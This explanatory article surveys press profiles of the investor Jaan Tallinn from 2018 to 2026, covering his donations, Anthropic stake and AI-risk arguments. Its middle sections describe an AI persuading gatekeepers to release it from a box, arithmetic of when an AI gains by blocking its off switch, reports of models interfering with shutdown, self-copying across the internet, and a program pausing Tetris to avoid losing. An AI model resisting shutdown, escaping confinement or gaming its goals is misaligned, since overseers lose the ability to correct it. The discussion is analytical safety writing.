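# Press profiles of Jaan Tallinn, from the 2019 Guardian long read to 2026

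## Who Jaan Tallinn is and what the press has published about him

Jaan Tallinn (born 1972) is an Estonian computer programmer, investor and donor who helped build two widely used internet programs of the early 2000s, Kazaa and Skype. Kazaa let people copy files directly from one another's computers, and Skype used similar "peer-to-peer" technology to carry phone calls. Before Kazaa, he studied theoretical physics at the University of Tartu and ran a small games studio, Bluemoon, with two schoolmates. He sold his Skype shares after the online auction company eBay bought the business in 2005, and has invested in other start-ups since.

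Since about 2009 he has also devoted time and money to one worry, that people will build machines they cannot control. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The institute's biography of him, *Jaan Tallinn*, lists seats on the United Nations' advisory body on AI and on the board of the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group.

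At the same time, he has invested in companies that build the technology. He was an early investor in DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010, and sat on its board; Google bought it in 2014. In 2021 he led the Series A (the first large round of outside investment) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Journalists keep going back to him in large part because he funds both the warnings and some of the work he warns about.

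Accounts differ on two details of this outline. Reporters usually call Tallinn a co-founder of Skype, whereas the Future of Life Institute, the World Economic Forum's *Jaan Tallinn* and an older biography from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, call him a "founding engineer". The second title is more exact, because Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis started the business and Tallinn was one of the programmers who made it work. Accounts also differ on when he made his fortune. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), Reed Albergotti writes that it came from a sale of Skype in 2009. Other accounts give 2005, when eBay bought the company. eBay sold most of Skype to a group of investors in 2009, which may explain the slip.

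### The ideas behind his warnings

Anyone writing about Tallinn for a general readership has to stop and explain a few terms. The clearest explanations are in Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a profile by the American journalist Mara Hvistendahl from the winter of 2018. (A profile here means an article whose main subject is one person, based on interviews, observation or records.)

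A superintelligence is an AI that surpasses human intellect across a broad range of areas. Hvistendahl contrasted it with the "narrow" systems of the time, such as a chess program that could play better than any human but couldn't clean a floor. A superintelligence could do both, and Tallinn came to believe that it might also become very good at manipulating people, using data from their smartphones. This breadth makes the idea alarming, since a program that can only play chess doesn't need to be contained.

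An existential risk is a threat to the survival of humanity. Nuclear war is the familiar example. It would qualify if its aftermath starved everybody, but not if it killed hundreds of millions of people and left the rest to rebuild. The Cambridge centre studies nuclear war, climate change and biological weapons as well as AI.

Hvistendahl used the term "friendly AI", an older name for an AI that will not destroy people in pursuit of the goals its makers give it. Researchers now more often talk about "alignment". The word "friendly" is misleading because the term has nothing to do with kindness or good conversation. The standard illustration comes from *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines an AI instructed only to make as many paper clips as possible. Without any malice, it might conclude that the atoms in human bodies would be more useful as paper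 clips.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. In a hypothetical case where the first successor takes twelve months to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next, the second would take six months, the third three, and every later generation would arrive within two years of the start. Real development also needs chips, electricity and experiments, which take time however clever the designer is, so people disagree about whether the intervals would shrink, stay the same or grow.

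In 2018 Hvistendahl wrote of an "explosion" that Tallinn feared. By December 2026 Tallinn was describing something he thought was already under way. In Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), he argues that AI's abilities are growing exponentially because developers increasingly use AI to create more of them. Strictly, this is a milder claim than the invented example above, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter, because exponential growth has a constant doubling time.

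### The articles and interviews

Journalists were asking Tallinn about these ideas well before they were regularly in the news. The American radio programme Marketplace interviewed him in December 2012, a month after Cambridge announced its new centre. The Wall Street Journal interviewed him in May 2013 about body sensors, existential risk and the idea that reality is a simulation. In 2016 the Telegraph wrote about his hopes for the technology behind Bitcoin.

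Hvistendahl's piece was much longer, and the Guardian published a version of it in March 2019 as a "long read", its name for long feature articles. Byrd Pinkerton wrote about him for Vox that June. The business press then began covering him. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, introduced him to Fortune's readers through an odd donation in cryptocurrency, and Albergotti's interview for Semafor came after the open letter of 2023. Three more pieces appeared in 2026: a Wall Street Journal article in September, an estimate of his fortune by Giacomo Tognini of Forbes in November, and a BBC interview in December.

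Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, dates Tallinn's BBC interview on *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, a weekly political show, to 5 December, which was a Saturday. Several other outlets carried his remarks the same day, so the BBC probably released them ahead of the Sunday broadcast.

| Date | Outlet and author | Form | Occasion or subject |
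|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2012 | Marketplace | Interview | "The rise of the machines", soon after the Cambridge centre's launch |
| 31 May 2013 | Wall Street Journal | Interview | Body sensors, existential risk, simulated realities |
| 20 June 2016 | Telegraph | Article | Bitcoin's technology and its uses |
| Winter 2018 | Popular Science, Mara Hvistendahl | Profile from observation and interviews | A conference in Cambridge; the magazine's "Danger" issue |
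| 28 March 2019 | Guardian, Mara Hvistendahl | Long read | The same reporting, for a newspaper's readers |
| 19 June 2019 | Vox, Byrd Pinkerton | Article with interview | His spending on AI safety |
| 13 November 2020 | Fortune, Jeremy Kahn | Business article from company filings | A gift to the London company Faculty AI |
| 28 April 2023 | Semafor, Reed Albergotti | Interview with the reporter's commentary | The open letter asking for a six-month pause |
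| September 2026 | Wall Street Journal | Business article | His gifts and holdings |
| 18 November 2026 | Forbes, Giacomo Tognini | Estimate of wealth | Anthropic's arrival on the stock market |
| 5–6 December 2026 | BBC, *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* | Broadcast interview | His call for governments to act |

The press's label for Tallinn has changed over these fourteen years. In 2020, Kahn opened his second paragraph with "Jaan who?" and explained Tallinn by comparison with Elon Musk. Weinberg calls him an "enigmatic billionaire" in *Anthropic's Elevator Problem*, a newsletter from the technology-business outlet The Information. After the BBC interview, The Brussels Times kept the old description in *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction [sic] due to AI* (2026), but The Express Tribune called him an "Anthropic investor" in *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within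 years* (2026), and Dina (2026) called him an "Anthropic backer" in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*. The newer label makes a better headline because it presents an owner warning against his own industry. But a reader who first meets him as a shareholder could easily suppose that he began to worry after he invested, when in fact he was paying for research into these dangers a decade before Anthropic existed.

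### What the different kinds of reporting can show

Hvistendahl ate with Tallinn in a college dining hall and again, on his last night in Cambridge, in the cellar of a steakhouse. This sort of access lets a reporter show how a person argues when the subject changes, which a single quotation in a news item can't do. At the second dinner the talk turned to whether an AI might have rights, and so to whether it might be conscious. Tallinn replied that nobody thinks a thermostat is conscious, but it is a serious inconvenience to anyone in a room it has set to minus 30 degrees. He typically sets aside the question of what an AI is, as he did here, and asks what it does.

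Because of this method, most of Hvistendahl's sources came from Tallinn's circle. The other guests at the steakhouse were the director of the centre Tallinn had co-founded and a researcher on AI policy. Stuart Armstrong, the expert she visited in Oxford, worked at an institute Tallinn helped to fund. She did find a dissenter in Terah Lyons, but Lyons then ran the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits that included several organisations Tallinn supports. This doesn't make the profile untrue, but the people around him largely shared his premises, and someone who rejected them outright might have drawn weaker answers from him.

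Kahn worked from accounts that Faculty had filed at Companies House, the British business registry. They list gifts from Tallinn of 350 units of the cryptocurrency Ether in January 2018 and 50 Bitcoins in March 2020, and show that his investment company held just under 9% of the shares. For such figures, filings are a better source than conversation with a donor, who may misremember them, because a company has a legal duty to report them correctly.

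Even here, the number of coins is more certain than their value. Faculty recorded the gift as an "intangible asset", so a fall in the price would lower its recorded value but a rise would not increase it. Estimates based on share prices have a different weakness. Tognini could calculate paper value for Forbes, meaning what a holding would fetch at the current share price before any of it is sold. This value changes every day the market is open.

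An article can draw on good records for some claims and still get others wrong. Kahn also described Tallinn as an early backer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Semafor, Tallinn offered to support OpenAI's safety research and met regularly with people there, but ultimately gave it nothing. Semafor's account is more believable because Albergotti had asked specifically about those dealings, while Kahn mentioned them in passing. Kahn further wrote that investing in DeepMind first gave Tallinn his fears. That cannot be right if, as Semafor reports, his decisive conversation with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took place in March 2009, the year before DeepMind began.

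In an interview, a reporter can press the subject and sometimes learn what he won't discuss. Tallinn would not tell Albergotti what he had discussed with Dario Amodei when Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start Anthropic. For that part of the story, Albergotti relied on unnamed people "familiar with the matter", whose accounts readers can't check. Interviews also differ in length. Tallinn had more than an hour and a half on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, which was enough time to cover the AI race, the origins of the safety movement and films. A television interview has to be much shorter, but it records the summary he chooses to give a mass audience, in his own words and on a known date.

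People repeat short versions of what Tallinn says, sometimes without the original source. Weinberg builds his newsletter around a remark he first heard from Tallinn, that the people who will decide the world's future could fit in an elevator. Tallinn was quoting a friend when he said it on a podcast.

None of these methods can establish whether Tallinn is right about AI. Hvistendahl quoted Lyons, who thought that biased algorithms deserved attention sooner, but that is only one person's judgement against another's. Albergotti gave his own opinion that large language models (the technology behind chatbots) were hardly guaranteed to lead to a "world-killing" superintelligence, but he offered no evidence for or against it. He then cited a critic, Alondra Nelson, a co-author of the US government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, who disagreed with Tallinn about what governments can do and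 did not address the forecast. Testing even one link in Tallinn's reasoning, such as the claim that AI now speeds up the making of better AI, would require measuring how much of that work the machines do and how much faster it goes as a result. A reporter spending a week in Cambridge is not equipped to do that research.

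## The reported portrait: Mara Hvistendahl's articles of 2018 and 2019

Hvistendahl's Guardian long read reworks her Popular Science profile, so a fact that appears in both rests on one piece of reporting. Both articles open with the same passage from an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, then move to Cambridge and Oxford. The most obvious change is in the headlines, which shift the focus from Tallinn to the danger of AI. Popular Science used "Can AI escape our control and destroy us?" and, directly underneath, named Tallinn as the man who "bankrolls" efforts to prevent it. The Guardian used "Can we stop AI outsmarting humanity?" and attributed the worry to "technologists" in general.

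Hvistendahl met Tallinn at a conference in Cambridge, which he attended because he wanted academics to take AI safety seriously. In the dining hall of Jesus College they sat with whoever was there, including a woman from Hong Kong who studied robotics and a British man who had graduated from Cambridge in the 1960s. The man raised the kind of objection that Tallinn's friends had long ago stopped raising, which made him useful to the profile.

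### From an essay to a cheque

In Hvistendahl's account, Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007, when he had sold his Skype shares and was looking for something to do. Yudkowsky had written more than 1,000 articles and blog posts, and Tallinn wrote a program to collect them, put them in date order and format them for his iPhone. He spent most of a year reading them, then emailed Yudkowsky to offer help, introducing himself as "one of the founding engineers of skype". Soon afterwards, on a trip to the San Francisco area, he met Yudkowsky at a Panera Bread café and talked with him for four hours. He then wrote a cheque for $5,000 to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

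Hvistendahl doesn't date the meeting, but she places her dinner at Jesus College nine years after it. That puts the meeting in 2009, the year Semafor also gives.

Her treatment of the essay is less reliable. She presents it as a prediction that humanity would cease to exist, which most readers will take as a warning, but Yudkowsky meant it as encouragement. Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay in *Sites* that November and summed up its advice as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!", the Singularity being the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. In *Raised in Technophilia*, on the website Read the Sequences, he says he first recognized in 1997 or 1998 that the survival of intelligent life was at risk. Even then, the danger he had noticed was molecular nanotechnology, and he concluded that people should hurry to build AI before nanotechnology arrived.

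So Tallinn was probably alarmed by something Yudkowsky wrote later. He more or less confirmed this in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018), an interview at an effective altruism conference, where he named recursive self-improvement as the idea that persuaded him. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed the idea in 1965, and Tallinn read Yudkowsky's version on the blog Overcoming Bias. The essay gives Hvistendahl a dramatic opening, but a reader who wants to test Tallinn's reasons will need other sources.

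### The argument behind the metaphors

Hvistendahl noticed that Tallinn defaults to metaphors when he isn't talking to programmers. He used several over the two dinners, and each expresses one premise of a longer argument that he never sets out in full.

Tallinn said that superintelligence is to us what we are to gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide to do with their forests, and he expects any large gap in intelligence to work the same way. But gorillas didn't design human beings, choose what they would want or test them before release, while AI developers at least try to do all of these things. The comparison therefore shows why the gap matters, but not that the less intelligent side has no influence over the outcome.

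Tallinn had put this premise more carefully in 2011, in a conversation with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, whose company he would invest in a decade later. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he argued that intelligence has disrupted the planet over the past 100,000 years, so systems as far above us as we are above insects would surely change it completely. He put the burden of proof on those who think preparation is useless, and compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one so unfamiliar that trying to defuse it would set it off. I. J. Good's idea and the history of our species are reasons to expect upheaval, but they don't show which research will help, and on that narrower point Amodei had the stronger argument.

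Tallinn also said that advanced AI could dispose of us as swiftly as humans chop down trees. The comparison assumes that AI would be indifferent to us, just as people who clear a wood for a road don't hate the trees. But people also plant and protect forests, so the outcome depends on what the stronger party values, which is the point in dispute. At the San Francisco conference he made the argument more literally, calling AI an environmental risk because people die within minutes if the temperature changes by a hundred degrees, and a machine has no reason of its own to keep it where we need it. This version is easier to check than a metaphor, though it still assumes a machine powerful enough to alter a whole planet's environment.

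The older man at Jesus College objected that an AI would need a body to take over. Tallinn replied that from a basement with an internet connection, "I could do a lot of damage". He was right that a network gives access to money, machinery and people. But a lot of damage is far short of extinction, and a man in a basement can also use a bank account, a legal identity and friends who trust him, which an AI might not have. His reply also assumes that the AI would have an internet connection, when withholding one is an obvious first precaution.

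Tallinn answered that precaution with the image of waking up in a prison built by "a bunch of blind 5-year-olds". An AI much cleverer than its makers would understand its constraints better than they did. The argument is plausible for software, because one overlooked bug may be enough to get out. It is less convincing for simple physical barriers, because an adult couldn't leave a sealed concrete room even if young children had built it. The image also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, so it can't be evidence that an AI would want to.

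The thermostat example from the second dinner illustrates the least disputed premise, that a machine can do harm without being conscious. It answers one objection but gives no reason to expect harm, and anyone in the room can adjust most thermostats.

Two steps are still missing. One is why a machine's goals would come out wrong, which Hvistendahl illustrated with examples of her own. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy VII built an AI that taught itself to play Nintendo games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused. This is a good small example of a badly stated goal, because the program followed its instructions but defeated their purpose. Murphy could, however, switch the program off.

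The other missing step is why nobody would correct the mistake in time. Tallinn's answer was recursive self-improvement, which might begin by accident in a laboratory and produce a system that nobody could turn off. By 2018 he was less sure. He told the conference that he looks for a "bug" in each argument and gives the argument some probability if he can't find one, and that he now gave some probability to a slower scenario. In that scenario, AI reaches or passes human level without understanding itself well enough to improve itself quickly, and the trouble comes from humans no longer being the best planners on the planet. The magazine profile of the same year describes rapid self-improvement but not the slower scenario. It also gives no odds, whereas in 2011 Tallinn had put the probability of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits".

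### What his money paid for

Hvistendahl reported that Tallinn had given more than $600,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and more than $310,000 to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the mathematician Stuart Armstrong worked and which closed in 2024. He had also put close to $200,000 into starting the Cambridge centre, bringing the total for the three to about $1.1 million. He was supporting 11 organisations, each with a different approach, in the hope that one would work. Hvistendahl gives no source for the figures. They date from early in his giving, since he said at the San Francisco conference that he had begun to scale it up only the year before.

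One line of research was confinement, or "boxing", which means holding an AI inside a physical structure or programming limits on what it can do. In a 2012 paper with Nick Bostrom, Armstrong proposed also restricting the confined AI to answering questions, making it what researchers call an "oracle". Since an oracle might still manipulate the people questioning it, Armstrong suggested limiting the length of conversations and banning questions whose answers could upend the world order. He also suggested telling the oracle to hold steady rough measures of human survival, such as the Dow Jones share index or the number of people crossing a street in Tokyo. Such measures have the same problem Murphy had with Tetris, because a clever system might keep the number steady while letting people come to harm.

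Karnofsky and Tallinn had argued about oracles at length in 2011. Karnofsky imagined something like Google Maps, which recommends a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn thought this was unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that asked the oracle what to do next and then did it. His example was a program that kept asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Events have favoured Tallinn on this point. Companies now sell language models connected to tools that carry out the models' suggestions, because customers find such agents useful.

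Hvistendahl offered one piece of evidence that a box might fail. Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in online chats while other people played the gatekeeper, and he says that three of the five let him out. His essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, also on Read the Sequences, adds details that weaken the result. The first two gatekeepers stood to win $10 and $20 by refusing, and both gave in. He then played three games for much larger stakes, won one, lost two, and stopped. Five games are too few to give a rate, the gatekeepers were volunteers who already argued about the question, and the rules kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can find out what persuaded them. The anecdote is a fair answer to someone who insists that no words could ever work, but it can't be used to estimate how often a trained guard would give in to a machine.

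#### The off switch

Armstrong also thought it might be necessary to build a "big red off button", a phrase from one of his papers. Tallinn had wanted something similar in 2011, hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly.

Tallinn told Hvistendahl that an AI must assign "equal value" to the worlds with and without it. Suppose an AI values finishing its task at 10 and being switched off at 0. If it expects someone to press the switch, it gains 10 by blocking it. Even if it thinks the chance of a press is only one in five, blocking gains it 2 on average, so it will block the switch whenever the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 2. If being switched off is also worth 10, blocking gains it nothing, however likely the press. Armstrong (2010) had worked out this idea eight years earlier in *Utility indifference*.

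The two values must match exactly. If being switched off is worth 11 and finishing the task is worth 10, the AI gains 1 by getting someone to press the switch. It has a similar incentive if being switched off stays at 10 but the task goes badly and finishing is now worth only 7. A perfectly indifferent AI has no reason to keep the switch working. If the wiring fails and repairing it would lower the AI's total by 0.1, the AI does better to leave the fault alone, because 10 is more than 9.9. Hvistendahl pointed out the simpler problem that an AI might already have copied itself several thousand times across the internet.

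Researchers have since worked on each of these weaknesses without agreeing on a solution. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses the neglected wiring by ranking access to the switch above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses deliberately choosing the lopsided case and making shutdown the AI's main goal. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem. The worry is also no longer purely theoretical. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests in which some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

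#### Teaching an AI what people want

According to Hvistendahl, researchers were most excited about having AI learn human values by observing people. Tallinn thought people had more in common than their politics suggest: "Almost everyone values their right leg. We just don't think about it." The AI would have to allow for people who say one thing and mean another, hold conflicting preferences or are drunk. Hvistendahl suggested that the trails people leave in apps and social media might guide it. However, those trails include much that people regret doing.

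If the approach worked, it would also help with the off switch. An AI that wants to do what people want might think its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, but letting a well-informed person stop the plan if it is bad is worth 6, so the AI has a reason to leave the switch alone. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues analysed this as the "off-switch game". *The Veto Variable* recounts that they also noticed a loophole. An AI with another way of learning whether its plan is good may prefer to disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty. The result holds only for an AI that is already trying to serve a person's wishes, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

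### Present harms and "gateway drugs"

Hvistendahl reported two complaints from people who themselves worry about AI safety. One, made by some of them, was that it is too early to restrict a superintelligence that nobody yet understands. Karnofsky and Tallinn had also discussed this. Karnofsky likened the work to designing Facebook before the internet, and Tallinn answered that someone with a terminal disease doesn't wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure. Tallinn's comparison holds only if the danger has been correctly identified, which Karnofsky doubted.

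The other complaint was that talk of rogue machines draws attention away from harms already happening, such as the biased algorithms that worried Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI. She warned of "building a world that we don't want to live in" if nobody dealt with these soon. But she also said that some present problems, including bias, are precursors of ones that a superintelligence might pose. If so, work on present problems is partly work on future ones, which leaves less to disagree about.

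Tallinn told Hvistendahl that superintelligence brings unique threats. He explained why at the San Francisco conference, describing a "stark phase change" between systems that are clever in certain domains and systems that develop technology themselves. He said work on the nearer problems might carry over, but that this was not obvious. So he and Lyons disagreed mainly about how much existing work would still be useful after that change, and in 2018 neither had the evidence to settle it.

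His manner made the gap look wider. When the older man at Jesus College tried to talk about the news, Tallinn said, "I am not interested in near-term risks", though he later funded work on present-day risks. He called the Cambridge centre's other subjects "gateway drugs" that would lead people to worry about AI. The remark is candid and unflattering to colleagues who had made careers in those subjects, but it overstates his own view. Asked in San Francisco whether any other risk was nearly as urgent as AI, he said that synthetic biology had "always been in a very close race" with AI, because synthetic biology seemed cheaper and easier to use for destruction.

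Tallinn hoped that AI researchers would follow the scientists who campaigned to limit nuclear testing after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He told Hvistendahl that the Manhattan Project's scientists could have insisted that innovation is always good, but were "more responsible than that". The precedent is awkward for him because those scientists organised after they had built the bomb and governments had seen it used, while his central fear is that the first AI accident would leave nobody alive to respond.

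### The missing investment

The Popular Science profile mentions DeepMind once, as the maker of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Hvistendahl doesn't say that Tallinn had invested in the company and sat on its board. His role was no secret; the biography in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* (2020) lists him as a "former investor director" there. Google had bought DeepMind four years before the profile appeared, so the omission didn't hide a current interest, but it made Tallinn seem like a donor watching the industry from outside. Knowing about his role would have made some readers trust him more and others less.

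The omission also spared Tallinn an obvious question about how his time at DeepMind fitted his views on profit. In San Francisco that year he said that he supported "almost entirely nonprofits", because an organisation that pursues both profit and the good of the world must trade one against the other.

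## Reports on his money: gifts, stakes in AI companies and his reasons

Tallinn had made an exception to his "almost entirely" in January 2018, when he gave Ether to Faculty AI, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. He gave the company Bitcoins in 2020. Kahn valued the Ether at about $434,000 and the Bitcoins at about $316,000, or $750,000 in all.

Tallinn was also an early investor in Faculty, so he stood to gain from any rise in the company's value. The conflict of interest was small, because he held just under 9 per cent of the shares and would have gained less than $68,000 even if the company's value had risen by the full amount of his gifts. He told Kahn that he gave cryptocurrency because he kept most of his wealth in it, and selling it first would have meant paying capital gains tax, leaving him less to give.

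The money supported work on the risks of present-day AI, such as bias and opaque decisions, although he had said in Cambridge that near-term risks did not interest him. He explained that this work overlaps with work on the risks of more advanced AI. Techniques that let a doctor see why a program recommends a treatment might also let engineers see what a system smarter than they are intends to do. That is plausible, but a method designed for a program that does not deceive may not work on one that is trying to mislead its makers.

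On Manifold in 2024, Tallinn said that AI companies turn almost every advance in safety into an advance in capability, because people who understand a model better can also make it cheaper or more powerful. Since he wants AI to slow down, this gives him reason to worry that his own gifts could speed it up. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, had made much the same point to Kahn, but as good news, comparing AI to cars, which became safer and faster together.

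Kahn's two doubtful claims, that DeepMind first alarmed Tallinn and that Tallinn was an early backer of OpenAI, both appear in sentences comparing him with Elon Musk. The comparison may have led Kahn to attribute parts of Musk's story to Tallinn. In his April 2026 interview on Manifold, Tallinn again dated his meeting with Yudkowsky to 2009, and said he has known Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, since about 2011. When Manifold's host, Steve Hsu, suggested in 2024 that Tallinn had been early in many leading AI companies, Tallinn named only DeepMind and Anthropic. This fits Semafor's report that he never gave OpenAI money but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and a donation would not appear among his investments.

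### The first round at Anthropic

The profiles also differ on how he came to invest in Anthropic. According to Semafor, Tallinn heard during the pandemic that Dario Amodei was leaving OpenAI and contacted him at once. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian summary of Tognini's Forbes profile, describes Amodei looking for investors in early 2021 and approaching Tallinn among others. Both could be true if Tallinn made contact first and Amodei later came back to ask for money. The difference matters because, if Amodei was approaching several people, one of the others might have provided the money if Tallinn had not.

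Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million Series A. He told Semafor he was pleased that a safety-focused laboratory would exist but also thought "this is proliferation". He worried that another capable laboratory would make the others hurry.

In April 2026, Tallinn said on Manifold that Hassabis had hoped to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind and then use it to make AI safer. According to Tallinn, the plan stopped working when OpenAI came along, followed by Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. He did not mention that he had helped fund Anthropic.

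He did not take a seat on Anthropic's board, though it would have given him the most direct influence an investor can have. Semafor reported that he wanted someone he trusted there instead, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Three years later he told Hsu's audience, in an explanation Semafor had not reported, that a seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. This makes sense, because a director must act for the company, and the institute was soon asking companies like Anthropic to stop training their most powerful models.

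### What he said had failed

Semafor's headline said that Tallinn "thinks he failed", but his own words, "Plan A failed", were narrower. Plan A was to invest in AI companies and steer them towards safety from inside. Semafor reported that he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups in the hope of doing so. He complained of a "dissonance" between companies' private concern and their public avoidance of any step that would address it.

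His example was that Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. This is weak evidence of dissonance, because a company can refuse to sign a petition while supporting regulation in other ways, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was "way more safety conscious" than any other laboratory he had seen, but he doubted whether even the most careful company should be doing such work.

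In 2026 he told Hsu that AI companies "don't really have much free will", because each must release its best model quickly to keep revenue and investment coming in. If he is right, a shareholder's advice can't do much, even when managers are sympathetic. He also said that he had less say at Anthropic as the board grew and events sped up, and that he could not make any company do something it did not want to do.

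In spring 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model, which Tallinn called the first serious counterexample to his belief that companies will not restrain themselves. When Hsu asked whether he had played a part, he answered, "Not directly." The best evidence for his investment therefore suggests that he may have picked a more careful company, but not that his stake let him make it more careful.

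### Displacing careless money

In 2024, a year after declaring Plan A a failure, Tallinn still gave the reasoning behind it when explaining his investments. He told Manifold that he invests to have a voice in a company and to displace investors who do not care about the danger. His main constraint was to avoid accelerating the companies, and for that reason, he said, "I'm always like a small investor." He was still investing, although by then a full-time team made most of the decisions.

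Whether an investment displaces other money or speeds a company up depends on how much other investors would have supplied without it. Tognini reported that Tallinn had put roughly $60 million into Anthropic over two rounds. If others would have supplied all of it, his investment changed only who owned the shares. If they would have supplied none, it gave Anthropic $60 million more for staff and computing. If they would have supplied $40 million, that much of his money displaced theirs and the remaining $20 million sped the company up.

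An investor can therefore displace other money without accelerating AI development, since a dollar that replaces another adds nothing to the company's budget. But he can't tell whether his dollar replaces another or adds to the total. Investors who lose their place in a round also keep their money, and may put it into a rival that cares less about safety. Buying shares from an existing holder would displace an investor without adding to the company's budget, because the payment goes to the seller.

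Leading a round makes acceleration more likely, because a lead investor usually negotiates the price and commits early, which reassures other investors. Even if Tallinn put his whole $60 million into the Series A, at least $64 million came from other people, and his commitment may have brought some of it in sooner. Amodei was also raising money almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, when a new laboratory with no product had a harder time attracting investors than in 2023, the year Google invested $300 million in Anthropic. Tallinn's money therefore probably added more to Anthropic's budget in that first round than the same sum would have added later.

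"Always like a small investor" describes Tallinn's position now better than his position when he led that round. InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the founders' new wealth, gives figures that imply the whole company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, and Tallinn's stake would be roughly 1 per cent of that. But he was a large investor when the company was new, which is when a company depends most on its investors.

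### The estimates of 2026

The Estonian business daily Äripäev put Tallinn first on its rich list in September 2026, with €10.3 billion. The list counted his Anthropic shares for the first time, according to *В портфеле лидера ТОПа самых богатых есть инвестиции* (2026) in Delovye Vedomosti, Äripäev's Russian-language sister paper. Some of his rise since the previous list therefore came from this change in method and the rest from real growth, as Anthropic's value had risen almost fifteenfold in a year and a half.

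On Äripäev's radio programme, the list's compilers thought he might have €25–30 billion within a year. One of them, Raivo Sormunen, said that everything depended on the price of Anthropic's shares, because they make up most of the fortune. The programme also used a forecast from Google's Gemini to guess whether $30 billion would put him among the world's hundred richest people. Hsu had also asked an AI for his figure of about $10 billion for the Anthropic stake, and he warned that it "could be totally wrong". Neither number is evidence of what Tallinn owns.

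By 19 November, Delovye Vedomosti's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) had raised the estimate to €15.5 billion, a little under $18 billion. Tognini's Forbes article, dated the day before, was headlined "The Anthropic Investor Most Worried About AI Dangers Is Now Worth $17 Billion". The two figures are close, but their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right, because both depend on what investors were willing to pay for the same shares.

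Tognini also reported that the stake was worth $18.3 billion at the first day's close, more than the whole fortune in his headline. The shares began trading on 19 November, so Forbes probably based the headline on the earlier offering price and added the closing value afterwards. The arithmetic is correct, since $18.3 billion is 305 times $60 million, but the multiple is less precise than it looks because "about $60 million" is rounded. If the true amount were $65 million, the multiple would be about 282.

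InternetUA reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. At the closing price, a stake of $18.3 billion would be about 188 million shares, which would have been worth $21 billion at the opening price. On that basis, Tallinn's stake lost about $2.7 billion on paper that day, roughly 19 times the total that Forbes said he had given away.

### What he has given and what he plans to give

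Forbes put his gifts at more than $140 million, about 0.8 per cent of the stake's closing value. That percentage is a poor measure of generosity because it compares money he has given away, valued at the time of each gift, with a paper value before tax and before the fall in price that a large sale might cause. He also made most of the gifts when the shares were worth a small fraction of their present price. His gifts total more than twice the $60 million in cash he put into Anthropic.

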